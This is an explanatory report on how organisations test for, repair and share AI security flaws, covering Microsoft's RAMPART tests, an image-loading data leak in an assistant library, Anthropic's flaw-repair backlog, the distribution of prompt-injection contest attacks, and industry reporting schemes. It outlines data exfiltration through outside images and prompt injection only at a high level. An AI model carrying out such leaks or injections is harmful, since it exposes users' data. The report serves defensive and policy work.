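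RAMPART is built on PyRIT, Microsoft's software for automating attacks. PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts (Microsoft, 2024). Security researchers use it to look for new failures in finished systems, whereas RAMPART is for engineers who are still building a system.

Because a model's answers vary, RAMPART can repeat a test and require, for example, that the agent act safely in at least 80% of runs. Teams need to choose this threshold carefully, because an assistant that leaks in 10% of runs would still meet the 80% rule about 96% of the time in a test of 20 runs. If the rule allowed no leaks, it would pass only about 12% of the time.

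For the image leak, engineers can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing the library without the model. They give it a link to an image on an unapproved website and check that it does not load the image. The library is ordinary code that should behave the same way every time, so one run is enough. Engineers should still run the whole attack on each assistant, with varied wording, in case data can get out another way.

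Microsoft used RAMPART and Clarity internally before releasing them, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. But Microsoft doesn't report in its announcement how many findings have become tests, how many returning faults the tests have caught, or whether products that use them fail less often. The best argument for such tests comes from ordinary software, where known flaws do come back. WebKit's developers, for example, accidentally restored a flaw they had fixed three years earlier.

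A company could measure this for itself:

return rate = fixed weaknesses that came back ÷ fixed weaknesses that testers rechecked

If an organisation has fixed 40 weaknesses, rechecked 25 and found that five had returned, its recurrence rate is 20%. Dividing by all 40 would give 12.5%, but that assumes the 15 unchecked fixes had held. Old weaknesses that appear in new products are worth counting separately because they suggest that the products' developers aren't using the shared fix, whereas a weakness that returns in the same product suggests a missing or poor regression test.

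No AI company appears to have published a return rate, the share of repairs that failed. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is Google's count of zero-days that were variants of known flaws, but it measures the share of attacks that resembled old ones.

### Who pays for the shared fix?

In the twelve-assistant company, each of the three teams with a known leak can patch its own product in five days. The team that maintains the library would have to spend ten days on a change that mainly helps other teams. If each team considers only its own budget, three assistants will be patched and four will still leak, even though three more days of work would have fixed all seven. A central budget for shared repairs would remove this problem.

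Red teams usually can't make the repairs themselves, and a report sent only to the product's manager may never reach the library's developers. Microsoft's approach with RAMPART is to have engineers write and run the tests and treat a failure like any other bug. This makes engineers responsible for the repairs, though they still need time to make them.

Microsoft reports that its most expensive safety failures almost always trace back to early design mistakes, such as giving an agent a tool without thinking through what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds such a mistake, developers have built most of the system. Clarity, a tool Microsoft released with RAMPART, prompts developers with questions about these decisions before they write code and records their reasons. A company could also apply lessons from earlier audits at this stage, for instance by asking whether a new assistant needs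 to display outside images at all.

An outside testing firm's contracts may limit what it can share. If the firm finds the image leak at three clients, it may be forbidden from warning a fourth, even if it knows that the fourth uses the same library. It could report the fault to the library's developer without naming any client, but only if the contracts allow that. A clause agreed before the audit would solve most of the problem if it let the firm reuse what it learned about the weakness and the attack, without the client's name or data.

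### When repair falls behind discovery

Finding more faults helps only if somebody has time to fix them. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. These are ordinary software flaws rather than failures of AI products, but they show where such a process slows down. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
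|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

More than half of the reported flaws (3,225) went to maintainers without the outside review. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

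On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. At the average rate since May, about 3.2 patches a day, clearing that backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

The number of repairs is uncertain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that an earlier version of the ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed, although Anthropic's headline figure at the time was 421. Garrity suspects that people hadn't reviewed the ledger carefully enough. Some patched flaws may also still be listed as reported, because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure window closes. By either count, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed.

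Some of the maintainers' work was avoidable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell in November because many reported findings turned out to duplicate others. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Of the flaws whose severity both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A red team would spare developers much of this sorting by sending them one report per weakness, with a list of the affected products.

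Companies that fix their own code seem to have kept up better than open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But neither figure shows what share of known flaws the company fixed, so the two companies' backlogs may have grown too.

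A company with a backlog should fix the most severe faults first and, among equally severe ones, favour the repair that protects more products for the same effort. In the twelve-assistant example, the library change fixes about 0.39 leaks per day of work, compared with 0.2 for a separate patch. The company could also turn off outside images in all eight assistants that use the library while it prepares the new version.

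### Sharing attacks between companies

The same library may also be in other companies' products, and the same attack may work on their models. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the indirect prompt injection contest published in March 2026, had to decide who should receive the successful attacks. They gave each participating AI company those on its own models and those on open-weight models. Only two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, received the full set. The public got 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model.

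This limits the damage from a leak, but it also keeps some of the most useful attacks from companies that could learn from them. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too, so both Anthropic's competitors and criminals had good reason to want them. As a partial solution, the organisers run the full benchmark on request. A company can then learn how often its model fails without receiving attacks on its competitors' models, but it would find the failures harder to fix without seeing the text that caused them.

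Researchers who find a flaw outside a contest often have to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most had a field for the model's name but not for other details that developers need, such as its version and whether the reporter used it through a website or another product. The paper found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

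FLARE-AI, which builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, replaces these forms with a single one that has six required fields. The system can send a report to several developers, incident databases and security agencies at once, and the reporter chooses which. It doesn't keep a central store of reports, which would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design, but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

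The largest AI developers share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as red teaming and improving safeguards.

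The Forum says this exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it names no particular fix and doesn't disclose how many flaws members have shared. It plans to include other developers of frontier models. That would still leave out the small company with the email assistant, although its product depends on a frontier model.

Information-sharing centres can reach more organisations. Industries such as finance and healthcare already have them, and the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI centre. It was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

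A newer US scheme, Gold Eagle, collects reports of software flaws found with AI. It had already begun to receive reports and prioritise patches when the government announced its details, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). It is also meant to validate reports and remove duplicates, which would help with the problems in Anthropic's ledger. The scheme would suit a fault like ShadowMQ but not a chatbot's dangerous advice.

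### Legal risks and what to share

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. They may also hold back if telling one another about a problem obliges them to report it to a regulator.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the law exempts shared information from public-records requests and stops regulators from using it for enforcement. The law also gives some protection from liability and competition law, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

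These protections may not last. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, that a temporary measure kept them in force only until 11 December and that industry groups wanted them extended to 2035. The law covers cyber threats and defences against them, so it might protect a company that shares a prompt injection but probably not one that shares a chatbot's bad advice to a grieving user.

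Competition law has had more attention, mostly because of a different kind of cooperation. The lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) alleges that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. Warning a competitor about a flaw is very different, though companies would take a real risk if they used the same meetings to agree on release dates or prices. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether agreements to slow or coordinate releases for safety reasons need special legal protection.

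Companies can avoid much of the risk by sharing the weakness and the fix more widely than the attack. A notice that a display library loads images from any website by default gives competitors little advantage, but everyone who uses the library can learn from it what to change. Even this notice could help attackers, so whoever finds the weakness should tell the library's developer first and allow time for a fix. Companies can limit the working attack to people who need it to test the fix. Once most users have installed the fix, publishing the attack does little harm. A prompt injection that exploits the model itself may never be completely fixed, so there may be no safe date to publish it.

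Companies can prove that they recorded a finding without revealing it. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding in its ledger, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but when Anthropic releases them, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the details haven't changed. A red team could do the same with findings it has to withhold. The hash wouldn't show that a finding was correct or serious, and Anthropic has withdrawn some of the findings in its ledger.
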